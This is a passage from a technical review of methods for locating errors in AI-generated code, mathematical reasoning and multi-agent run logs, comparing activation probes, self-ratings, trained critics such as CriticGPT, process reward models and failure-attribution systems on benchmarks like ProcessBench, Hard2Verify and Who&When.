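| Writer | Lines marked wrong | Top-1 hits: probe | Top-1 hits: random | Top-3 hits: probe | Top-3 hits: random |
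|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 42% | 62% | 38% | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 49% | 19% | 71% | 38% |

The GPT-OSS-20B probe's 71 percent is arguably a stronger result than the Qwen3-Coder probe's 81 percent, which the thesis emphasises. GPT-OSS-20B's programs had fewer wrong lines to hit, and its probe scored 33 points above chance, compared with 22 points for Qwen3-Coder's.

Klassert recommends using one probe to select programs that are probably wrong and a second to rank their lines. The hit rates assume that the first probe makes no mistakes. In actual use, it would pass some correct programs to the second probe, and the programmer would search their ranked lines for an error that did not exist.

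*Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes activations only at line breaks. According to Gros and Devanbu, it first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector with a few active features, and then trains a classifier on existing line-level repair labels. The autoencoder doesn't require labels, so training it first could reduce the number the classifier needs. Klassert cites a best top-3 hit rate of 64 percent, on a collection of code-editing tasks. This can't be compared directly with the figures above, because the chance of a random hit may be very different.

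Some evidence suggests that a single vector per line loses information. In Klassert's experiment on known-wrong programs, a probe using only the last code token of each line ranked a wrong line first in 57 percent of Qwen3-Coder's programs and 34 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's. Scoring every token and taking the highest score in each line raised these figures to the 62 and 49 percent in the table. These probes did not use a sparse autoencoder, and adding one might have narrowed the gap.

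### Syntax trees recovered from hidden vectors

*CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses activations less directly. It relies on syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest inside each other. In the circular shift, the comparison on line 3 contains `shift`, `>=` and `len(s)`, and the `if` statement contains both the comparison and line 4.

CoHalLo starts with a small pretrained code model and trains it further to decide whether a program contains an error. A probe then tries to recover the program's syntax tree from this model's vectors. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, the probe predicts the depth and type of the smallest part of the tree that contains both. CoHalLo assembles these predictions into a tree and compares it with the real one. For every part that the two trees share, it adds 1 point to the tokens in that part, or 1.5 if the part is a condition,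 a loop or an error handler. It treats the lines with the most points as the most suspicious.

CoHalLo assumes that training on error detection should strengthen the information that matters for errors and weaken the rest, so the structures that can still be recovered should be the ones near the error. This seems a large assumption, since a structure might survive because it is common or easy to reconstruct. The scoring also favours long lines and conditions, whether or not they are wrong. In the circular shift, this would move line 3 up the ranking whether it contained the incorrect `>=` or the correct `>`, because the tree has the same shape either way. CoHalLo could distinguish the two versions only if the change affected how well the probe recovered the tree.

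CoHalLo's labels are better than those derived from automatic repairs. Twenty annotators checked 15,000 programs written by six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and marked the wrong lines in 6,683 of them. Using the best of four small code models, CoHalLo ranked a wrong line first in 43 percent of cases and among the top three in 61 percent.

CoHalLo does less well on two other measures, which treat all the code as one body of text to inspect. The 1 percent of the code that it ranked highest contained about 5 percent of the wrong lines, five times as many as a random selection would. But this advantage soon shrank. Finding 20 percent of the wrong lines took reading about 15.5 percent of the code, compared with about 20 percent when reading at random.

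### From code to prose

If a probe trained on code could also find errors in ordinary text, it would greatly reduce the need to label prose by hand. Gros and Devanbu trained a probe on a 0.5B reader using only code written by GPT-4o, then tested it on 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of hallucinated and correct answers from several subject areas.

The probe had an AUC of 0.72, but it was overconfident until Gros and Devanbu fitted new scaling parameters to HaluBench itself, which raised the skill to 0.07. Probes on higher layers transferred less well. The middle layers may encode a more general signal that something is wrong, although a probe could also gain some accuracy by recognising subject areas with more hallucinations.

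This experiment scored each answer as a whole, so it doesn't show that a code-trained probe can find the false words in a paragraph. Klassert cites *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2024) as evidence that probes trained on prose can locate unsupported passages in tasks such as summarisation. The same paper suggests that planted hallucinations may look different in the activations from ones a model produces by itself, so Klassert trained on models' own mistakes rather than on programs with inserted bugs. In research on prose, too, probes often lose accuracy on subjects and tasks they weren't trained on.

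### Can a small model oversee a much larger one?

Gros and Devanbu see their 0.5B reader as encouraging for the oversight of advanced AI. It could solve almost none of the programming problems itself, but it helped find errors in code from much more capable models. If this holds in general, people might be able to supervise a powerful model with a weaker one that they understand better or trust more.

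The paper's abstract describes the writers as "many orders of magnitude larger" than the reader, while its discussion gives a factor of 10 to 100. The second description is easier to defend. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B is about 14 times the size of the 0.5B reader. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, but a model four orders of magnitude larger than the reader would have 5 trillion parameters.

The pooled results support a modest version of the claim. On GPT-4o's code, replacing the 0.5B reader with one 14 times larger raised skill only from 0.19 to 0.22. Recognising that a line is likely to need an edit evidently takes much less capability than writing the correct line.

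But the small reader needed labels from hidden tests and from patches by o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both stronger than the models that wrote the code. For problems that no available model or person can solve, there would be no such patches. The probe would have to transfer from easier problems, and the results on held-out collections give little reason to expect it to do so well. Gros and Devanbu suggest that human experts could label the roughly one thousand examples needed for problems beyond current models, which would extend the method as far as the experts' ability.

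The comparison between writers is also discouraging. The same 0.5B reader had a skill of 0.31 on Qwen's code but 0.19 on code from GPT-4o, the stronger programmer. With only two writers, whose error rates differed, this is weak evidence of a trend, but it is what one would expect if better models make subtler mistakes.

A larger reader might not solve the problem. On the held-out collections, the 7B reader never did better than the 0.5B reader on GPT-4o's code. It did better on Qwen's HumanEval+ and MBPP+ solutions, where it was reading its own output, but worse on Qwen's repository code. Gros and Devanbu suspect that a larger reader's longer vectors make it easier for the probe to overfit by learning details of the training programs that don't recur elsewhere.

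## Asking a model to point at the error

Asking a model where the error is takes only the output's text and a prompt, whereas a probe needs labelled errors to train on and access to a model's activations. The judging model may be the one that wrote the output or a different one, and it may be given a reference solution or only the original request.

### Stated confidence, line by line

Gros and Devanbu had each model review its own finished program and rate its confidence in every line from 0 to 1. The models could reason before answering, and GPT-4o's responses averaged about 430 tokens. About 4 percent of them had the wrong format, and Gros and Devanbu replaced those ratings with the base rate.

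The table compares GPT-4o's ratings with the method that uses five repeated samples. All the columns except the AUC give line-level skill.

| Problems | Ratings, unscaled | Ratings, scaled | AUC of ratings | Five variants, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four collections | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| HumanEval+ | **0.37** | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| MBPP+ | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
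| RepoCod | −0.98 | 0.03 | 0.63 | **0.19** |

On the short exercises in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the ratings were useful without any scaling. However, the HumanEval+ result is based on only 24 wrong programs, and the tasks have been public since 2021, so GPT-4o may have seen solutions to them in training.

On RepoCod's functions from real projects, the ratings were far too high. Roughly half the tokens in GPT-4o's functions needed an edit, and its skill was −0.98, about what it would have got by rating every line as certainly correct. If half the lines are wrong, such ratings have a Brier score of 0.5 against a reference score of 0.25, which gives a skill of −1. Scaling corrected the overconfidence but left almost no skill, because the ratings barely separated wrong lines from correct ones. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B also had no skill on RepoCod after scaling, scoring 0.00 compared with 0.39 on MBPP+.

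For code in a real project, asking the model to write the function five more times was a better guide to where the errors were than asking it which lines it doubted. Gros and Devanbu think better prompts or special training could make the model's ratings of its own lines competitive.

### Critics that quote the faulty passage

A judge can also write comments instead of numbers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to review code. CriticGPT quotes passages from an answer and attaches a comment to each, so the reader can see where each alleged error is.

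Training a critic requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones, and people often can't check an obscure complaint. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should find. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it.

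CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, raters preferred models' critiques to people's in 63 percent of cases.

The weakness was invented bugs. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real problem and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest

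S = r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages and λ sets how much length counts. Suppose one critique has a reward of 2.0 and three quotations, and another has a reward of 1.4 and six quotations. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.0, so the short critique wins. With λ = 0.3, they are 2.9 and 3.2, and the long one wins. McAleese and colleagues could move along this trade-off but did not know which point on it was best.

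Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. Their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques contractors wrote without it.

Recent studies of reasoning mostly prompt a general-purpose model instead of training a separate critic. Progress in general models may have made such training less valuable. McAleese and colleagues had estimated, by rough extrapolation, that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as a CriticGPT trained without the search over candidates.

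### Naming the first wrong step

When a model judges a chain of reasoning, it usually has to identify the first error. An early source of labels was PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. People had rated the steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems, and researchers used these ratings to train *process reward models*, which score each step. ProcessBench later provided a common test for finding the first error.

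A process reward model locates an error using a threshold. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, the model estimates after each step the probability that the reasoning so far is valid. The first step where the probability falls below 0.5 is the predicted error, and if it never does, the solution counts as correct. If the probabilities after four steps are 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the predicted error is step 3. The paper found that a reward model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1 score on ProcessBench, and concluded that proper step labels still matter for this task.

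Models now score high on ProcessBench, at least on its easier problems. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions to grade-school and high-school competition problems. The model identified the exact step containing the error in 85 of the wrong solutions and came within one step in 94. It accepted 97 of the correct ones, for an F1 score of about 91. However, Theron gave it the reference solutions, which a monitor of new answers would not have, and left out ProcessBench's Olympiad problems. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several reward models had generalised poorly to ProcessBench's harder problems.

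*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, most of them proofs without a short final answer to check. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or on a claim the solution had not justified.

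The table gives F1 scores, calculated as for ProcessBench, for deciding whether a solution contains any error and for naming the first wrong step.

| Judge | Any error? | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Even GPT-5 was about 20 points worse at localisation than at detection. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, more than twice its score here. The weakest judges accepted almost every solution. Judging by the averages that Pandit and colleagues report, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98 percent of correct solutions and located the first error in about 1 percent of the wrong ones. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better.

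Pandit and colleagues also point out that many process reward models estimate whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, not whether the step is valid. These questions differ for proofs, which have no short answer to reach. Among other tests, *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies step-by-step judging to logic and science, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies it to agents that use tools.

### Comparing a solution with its own correction

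*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested how much seeing a correct solution helps a model name the first wrong step in an incorrect one. The test used 1,002 wrong attempts at grade-school problems from a collection called VtG and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems from PRM800K. Each model received the problem and the attempt alone, with the reference solution, or with a corrected version of the attempt.

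The model first produced a corrected version by rewriting the reference solution to follow the student's method, changing only what was needed to make the attempt right. The table shows the percentage of attempts for which each model then named exactly the right step.

| Model | VtG: alone | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected | PRM800K: alone | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
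| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Random guesses would have been right 18 percent of the time on VtG and 10 percent on PRM800K, where solutions were longer. For GPT-4o, the corrected version scored 5.7 points higher than the reference on PRM800K but one point higher on VtG, a difference of about ten solutions that could be chance.

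The corrected version helps because a reference solution may reach the answer by another route. Suppose a school has 4 floors with 6 rooms each and 5 desks in every room, and the question is how many desks two such schools have. The reference calculates 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 rooms and then 48 × 5 = 240 desks. A student writes:

1. 6 × 5 = 30 desks per floor
2. 4 × 30 = 120 desks per school
3. 120 + 2 = 122 desks in total

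None of the student's numbers appears in the reference, so a judge that compares the two might object to step 1, which is correct. Like a minimal patch to code, the corrected version keeps steps 1 and 2 and changes step 3 to 120 × 2 = 240, so its first difference from the student's work is at the error.

Srivatsa and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict when a model would find the error. The most informative feature was how closely the comparison solution matched the student's work up to the first error. Whether the model could solve the problem by itself was among the least informative.

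The method fails if the correction is bad. Qwen2.5-Math 72B, a model specialised in solving problems, sometimes left the student's mistake in place and added more false steps so that the final answer matched the reference. The first difference between the student's solution and the corrected one then came after the real error. In a manual check, only about 70 percent of its corrections were accurate, compared with more than 93 percent for most of the other models. In one case it copied the student's mistake even though it could solve that step correctly when given the problem alone.

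### Models that search their own reasoning

A model that could detect its errors as it made them would not need a separate judge. Theron tested four open models with between 7 and 15 billion parameters on mathematics problems that each model solved only some of the time. After every step, the model had to state, as percentages, its confidence in that step and its confidence that the solution was still on track. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in 2,017 of the solutions, without seeing the percentages. Theron checked 30 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 28.

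At the first error, the models' average confidence that they were on track ranged from 95.1 to 99.9 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, confidence dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7 percent of first errors, but also at 4.1 percent of correct steps at the same depth. In the other three models, it dropped that much at no more than 1.6 percent of first errors.

Theron also measured how well the ratings separated steps before the first error from all the steps after it. Later steps are more likely to follow an error, so assuming that later steps are worse gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.74. Comparing only steps at the same position removes this effect, and the ratings then had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.56, which is close to guessing.

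Reviewing a finished answer seems to work better. When Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rated the lines of its own completed programs, its AUC was 0.71. This is only a rough comparison because the models and tasks differ, but a model reviewing a finished answer can at least see what each step led to. Theron's models were also small and had no special training in long reasoning. Models that habitually stop to reconsider may monitor themselves better.

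Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, changed how the model writes its reasoning. Their system, Thought-ICS, prompts the model for one thought at a time (an observation, calculation or deduction) and numbers each one. When a solution has the wrong answer, the model reads the numbered thoughts and identifies the first incorrect one. The system can then discard that thought and everything after it, and try again. In the comparison condition, the model wrote ordinary continuous reasoning and had to quote the passage containing the error.

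Samanta and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six collections of problems. They counted an attempt as successful if the model pointed to the first error or anywhere before it, because the text it kept would then contain no mistake. The models succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of cases when the reasoning was divided into separate thoughts, compared with 30 to 45 percent when it was continuous, because they then tended to point too late.

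This measure would give a perfect score to a model that always named its first thought as the error. The larger models' answers clustered around the reference location, so this strategy does not explain their results. The reference location is itself uncertain, because it came from three other models, which all named the same thought in only 51 percent of cases. When the three disagreed, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest thought that any of them had named.

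The experiment also changed both how the model wrote its reasoning and how it reported the error at once. Choosing a number is easier than quoting a passage exactly. Splitting continuous reasoning into numbered steps after the model has written it would show how much of the improvement comes from the numbers alone.

All these solutions were known to be wrong. When the models had to decide that for themselves, they flagged 68 percent of wrong answers but also 33 percent of correct ones. Asking nine times only shifted the balance, much as longer critiques did for CriticGPT:

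| Rule for flagging an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check objects | 68% | 33% |
| Any of nine objects | 95% | 69% |
| Most of nine object | 70% | 30% |
| All nine object | 35% | 5% |

### Searching backwards from the visible error

Wang and colleagues first look for a suspicious place using the two checks described earlier, which compare each step with what comes before and after it. They then search for the error's origin in a separate stage.

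If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method divides it into smaller steps and checks them again, in case the long step had hidden something harmless. The earliest remaining problem becomes an anchor. A language model then reads the whole solution and proposes up to five possible origins, with the anchor kept on the list. For each candidate, the method rewrites the step and repeats the local checks. A rewrite that removes the inconsistency counts in favour of that candidate. In a final call, a model uses this evidence and the order of the steps to choose one candidate.

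On the 400 grade-school solutions in ProcessBench, the gains over a simpler checker that only reads forwards were small. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions in which each method found the first error and, in brackets, the percentage of correct solutions it accepted.

| Model used for the checks | Forward only | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.1 (94.8) | 68.1 (94.3) |
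| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.0 (97.4) | 76.8 (90.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 (95.3) | 80.7 (95.3) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6 (93.3) | 70.5 (92.8) |

With DeepSeek, the difference is about two solutions. With the larger Qwen model, the search found more errors but also rejected more correct solutions.

The improvement was clearer on 450 chains of medical reasoning, half of them with planted errors. In such chains, a wrong diagnosis early on can make the later steps look sensible. Qwen2.5 32B located 40 percent of the errors, up from 28 percent, but accepted 71 percent of the correct chains, down from 82 percent. DeepSeek rejected more than half of the correct chains. A user would need a good reason to believe that a chain contained an error before trusting the location the method gave.

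Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 32B on the grade-school problems with parts of the method removed. Without the final choice among candidates, the model located 45 percent of the errors, fewer than the 56 percent it located with none of the three additions. Extra checks on each step made the results worse unless the method also traced the problem back to its source.

### When the judge shares the writer's mistake

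A judge may accept an error because it has made the same mistake as the writer. A model that wrote `>=` because it misread the exception in the circular shift would approve line 3 for the same reason.

Suppose the judge shares the misconception behind a proportion m of the errors and never finds those, but finds a proportion d of the rest. It then finds

(1 − m) × d

of all the errors. With m = 0.3 and d = 0.8, that is 56 percent. More attempts or longer reasoning might raise d, but the total can't exceed 70 percent while m stays the same. A different model could lower m, provided that it does not share the misconceptions, and models trained on similar text may well share many of them.

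The size of m is hard to determine from existing results. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint (saved set of parameters) as the ChatGPT models tested, and it still found many of their bugs. But people had either inserted those bugs or already caught them, so the tests left out errors that both people and the model overlook. Pandit and colleagues used GPT-5 as one of the writers and one of the judges, but its overall score as a judge combines results on its own solutions with results on those of two other models.

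Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak correlation between solving a problem and locating the error in someone else's attempt. This suggests that judges miss many errors for reasons other than a gap in their mathematical knowledge. The correlation does not measure how often a judge misses an error that it would have made itself.

Comparisons that do use a different model usually change something else too. On Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's programs, the model's own ratings had a scaled skill of 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the probe on the 0.5B reader. But that probe was trained on labelled errors, and reading the 7B model's own activations worked about as well, so the labels probably mattered more than the change of model. Claude Opus 5.5 found errors that Theron's four models had missed, but it was far more capable and had the reference solutions.

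A fair test would compare two judges of similar ability, one of which wrote the output, on errors identified by hidden tests or human experts. Until someone runs it, using a different model as the judge is a sensible precaution, but nobody has measured its benefit well. There is better evidence for giving the judge outside information. The reference solution raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 9 points on VtG and 4 points on PRM800K, and a failing test would be evidence against the misreading of the circular shift, whichever model had made it.

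## Finding the step that made an agent fail

The record of an agent's run is usually longer and more complicated than a worked solution to a mathematics problem. It can include dozens of steps by several agents, which pass plans, search results and code to one another, and much of the text may be material the agents fetched. *Failure attribution* is the task of finding the step that made the run fail and the agent that took it.

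An agent's early mistakes often become visible late in a run. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its attempts to recover went wrong too. Those attempts look worse than the click, so a monitor that judges each step separately tends to identify one of them as the cause of the failure. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this *downstream contamination*.

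The usual goal, as in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, is to find the decisive step. This is the earliest step that passes a *counterfactual test*, meaning that correcting it would have made the run succeed. A method has to name this step and the agent that took it. *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which it names the right step, and *agent accuracy* is the share in which it names the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve, because a run has only a few agents and a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

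### Three ways to read the log

The Who&When collection contains 184 failed runs on questions that require tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and range from 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs.

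*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* compared three strategies for using a model as the judge. The judge can read the whole log at once and name the agent and the step. It can read the log step by step and stop at the first step it considers a mistake. Or it can do a binary search, in which it repeatedly decides which half of the remaining log contains the mistake until one step is left, which takes seven decisions for a log of 128 steps.

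The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, in percent, when it did not know the right answer to the question.

| Strategy | Agent: algorithm-generated | Agent: hand-built | Step: algorithm-generated | Step: hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | **51.1** | **53.4** | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | **8.8** |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | **19.1** | 4.2 |

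Reading the whole log was clearly the best strategy for finding the agent at fault, probably because the judge could compare all the agents' behaviour. On the algorithm-generated runs, no strategy found the faulty step more often than random guessing would. Giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task raised the step-by-step strategy's accuracy at finding that step to 25.5 percent on those runs.

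The paper concludes that reading step by step is best for finding the step, since it did best in three of the four combinations of run type and access to the answer. But the evidence is thin. On the hand-built runs in the table, it was correct on five runs and binary search on four. Reading step by step also stops at the first mistake, which may be harmless. In the earlier example of an agent editing a spreadsheet, it would stop at the misspelled file name in step 2, which the agent corrected, and never reach the wrong row in step 5.

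The ranking of the three strategies changes with newer models. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran the strategies on all 184 runs with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. With all three models, binary search found the exact step more often than reading step by step, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Reading the whole log was still the worst, finding the exact step in 15 to 18 percent of runs.

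But the whole-log judge was often close. With GLM-5.2, it named the exact step in 17.9 percent of runs and came within one step in 46.7 percent. The large gap suggests that it often found the right episode but miscounted or chose the neighbouring message. The whole-log judge, which is the cheapest strategy, may therefore be enough for a reviewer who only needs to know where to start reading, at least on short runs.

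### Following errors from step to step

A person debugging a run would ask where each piece of information came from and who used it. Several recent methods have a model reconstruct these dependencies before it chooses the step that caused the failure.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model write down how the task should go. The model is given the question, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between. Withholding those steps is sensible because a run can be consistent with its own early mistake. FALAT then summarises the run at several levels of detail and picks out steps that depart from the expected course or whose action doesn't match the stated reasoning.

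Next, FALAT labels how each suspicious step relates to later ones. A later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. Another label marks steps whose output is never used. In the spreadsheet run, the retry corrects the misspelled name, so step 2 is no longer a candidate. Saving the file at step 6 builds on the edit at step 5, so the blame moves back to step 5. The model then judges, for up to three remaining candidates, whether correcting that step would have produced the right answer. Finally, FALAT compares the selected step with its neighbours.

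FALAT's best step accuracy was 46.0 percent on the algorithm-generated runs, using MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1 percent on the hand-built ones, using DeepSeek V3.2. In a test with GPT-5.4 mini on the algorithm-generated runs, removing the layered summaries lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, while removing the dependency labels lowered it by 4.7. Breaking a run into manageable pieces seems to matter at least as much as tracing errors through it.

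Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, builds two graphs. One records how steps use earlier instructions, results and conclusions. The other starts from suspicious steps and traces where their errors came from and what happened to them afterwards. On long runs, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the rest.

In one example, the task was to count the films that two top-ten rankings had in common. An agent retrieved the rankings at step 12, a second agent compared them at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. DeFA connected the three steps and compared the retrieved table with the second agent's reading of it. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the agent had left it out and counted the film below it instead. The retrieval was correct and the final step only repeated the count, so DeFA identified step 16 as the cause of the failure, as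 the human annotators had.

With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7 percent of the 184 runs, compared with 43.5 percent for the best of seven other methods using the same model. When Deng and colleagues gave the final judge the same candidate steps without the error graph's connections, accuracy fell to 40.2 percent. This is good evidence that the connections help with choosing between candidates as well as finding them.

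Besides dependencies, a judge can use constraint violations as evidence. AgentRx, one of the methods in the comparison, checks a run against constraints and gives the judge a list of confirmed violations. For the spreadsheet task, a constraint might require the edited row to contain the product named in the request. These constraints work like conditions written at intermediate points in a program. AgentRx scored between 35.9 and 39.7 percent, depending on the model. The judge still has to decide whether a violation made the run fail.

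### Learning from successful and failed runs

All these systems need several calls to a capable model. An approach that uses less compute reads a model's activations for each step and learns which steps look suspicious, but it is hard to find enough labelled failures to learn from.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, avoid labels by training only on successes. Their system, OAT, represents each step as a vector, an average of Qwen3.5-27B's activations over the step's text. From about 100 successful runs, it learns a differential equation for how these vectors change as a run proceeds. Given a failed run, it scores each step by the squared distance between the actual vector hₜ and the one that the equation predicts, ĥₜ:

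eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

Scoring a run takes at most a few hundredths of a second once the activations are available. On Who&When, OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the labelled one in 45 percent of runs, while GPT-5, asked to list the faulty steps, included it in 28 percent. In tests by *ReCast*, OAT's top choice alone was right in only 9.7 percent of algorithm-generated runs and 5.2 percent of hand-built ones, no better than guessing. An unusual step isn't necessarily wrong, since a clever recovery from a mistake may look just as unusual as the mistake.

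Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues learn from failures instead, without knowing which step was at fault in each. Their system, SOAP, assumes that most steps even in failed runs are ordinary. It collects the activation vectors from these runs and finds the main directions in which they vary. Ordinary steps tend to have large components along a certain band of these directions, and decisive errors smaller ones. If q is a step's average squared component along the band, its score is

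S = 1 / (q + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

SOAP then corrects for downstream contamination. It measures how much attention the model pays to each earlier step when it reads a later one, and uses these weights, w, to pass suspicion back. Step i gains a share γ of the weighted average score of the steps that follow it:

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γ × ( Σ wᵢₜSₜ / Σ wᵢₜ ), summed over all later steps t

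Suppose that a run has three steps. An agent retrieves a table, another misreads it, and a third reports the wrong total. Their scores are 1.0, 2.0 and 2.4, so the final report looks worst. When the model reads step 3, 80 percent of its attention to earlier steps goes to step 2 and 20 percent to step 1. When it reads step 2, all of it goes to step 1. With γ = 0.6, the new scores are

- step 1: 1.0 + 0.6 × (1 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 2.4) / 1.2 = 2.24
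- step 2: 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 3.44
- step 3: 2.4, since nothing follows it

The misreading at step 2 now ranks first.

With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP was right in 47.6 percent of the algorithm-generated runs and 34.5 percent of the hand-built ones. Passing suspicion back added about 8 points to the first figure but only about 1 point to the second, even though downstream contamination should matter most in long runs. The method isn't entirely label-free, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled steps from a fifth of the runs to choose the band, the layers and γ.

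*ReCast* uses labels throughout. For Who&When, it trains on 1,496 other failed runs with a marked decisive step and 1,044 successful ones. It selects the layers of Qwen3.5-27B whose activations best separate decisive steps from the rest, measures how far each step is from the average step in a successful run, and trains a small network to rank the decisive step first. It reached 45.4 and 33.3 percent on the two halves. Giving the network the whole run instead of one step at a time added only about a point, possibly because the activations for each step already reflect everything before it.

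*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares small models' answers with the predictions of probes trained on their activations. When asked directly, Qwen 2.5 7B identified the step that caused the failure in at most 14.3 percent of algorithm-generated runs, while a probe on the same model identified it in 47.6 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model contains the information but fails to express it. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled runs and could pick up patterns such as where in a run the annotators usually placed the error.

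They also tried to bring the information into the model's own answer. Some attention heads (components that determine which earlier text the model draws on) concentrate on the faulty step, and others strongly influence the step number the model writes. The researchers took a vote among the first group and added the winning step's signal to the second. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs rose to 30.2 percent, still well below the probe's.

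### The best figures so far

The table lists the strongest results on Who&When. The last column is the average of the results on the two halves, weighted by their size, except for DeFA, where it is the reported result for all runs.

| Method | Underlying model | Algorithm-generated | Hand-built | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | – | – | **52.7** |
| Prompt only | GPT-5.6 Terra | **52.4** | 35.7 | 47 |
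| Prompt only | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | **39.3** | 44 |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 | 43 |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4 | 33.3 | 42 |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0 | 25.9 | 40 |

The two prompt-only results come from Zheng and colleagues. A recent model with an ordinary prompt did about as well as most of the specialised systems, which had used smaller or older models. Part of the progress since 2025 therefore comes from better underlying models.

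The rows do not all cover the same runs. SOAP's figures come from half the collection, because the other half supplied its reference runs and settings. The prompt-only percentages are consistent with a test on 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-built runs. Those hand-built runs averaged 29 steps, compared with 52 for the full set. The 39.3 percent for Opus 4.8 would then be 11 runs out of 28, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 24 and 58 percent.

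Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more informative. DeFA has the best of these, leading its nearest rival by 8 to 10 points on each of three models. But even DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2 percent of runs with 33 or more steps, which are the runs a person would most like help with.

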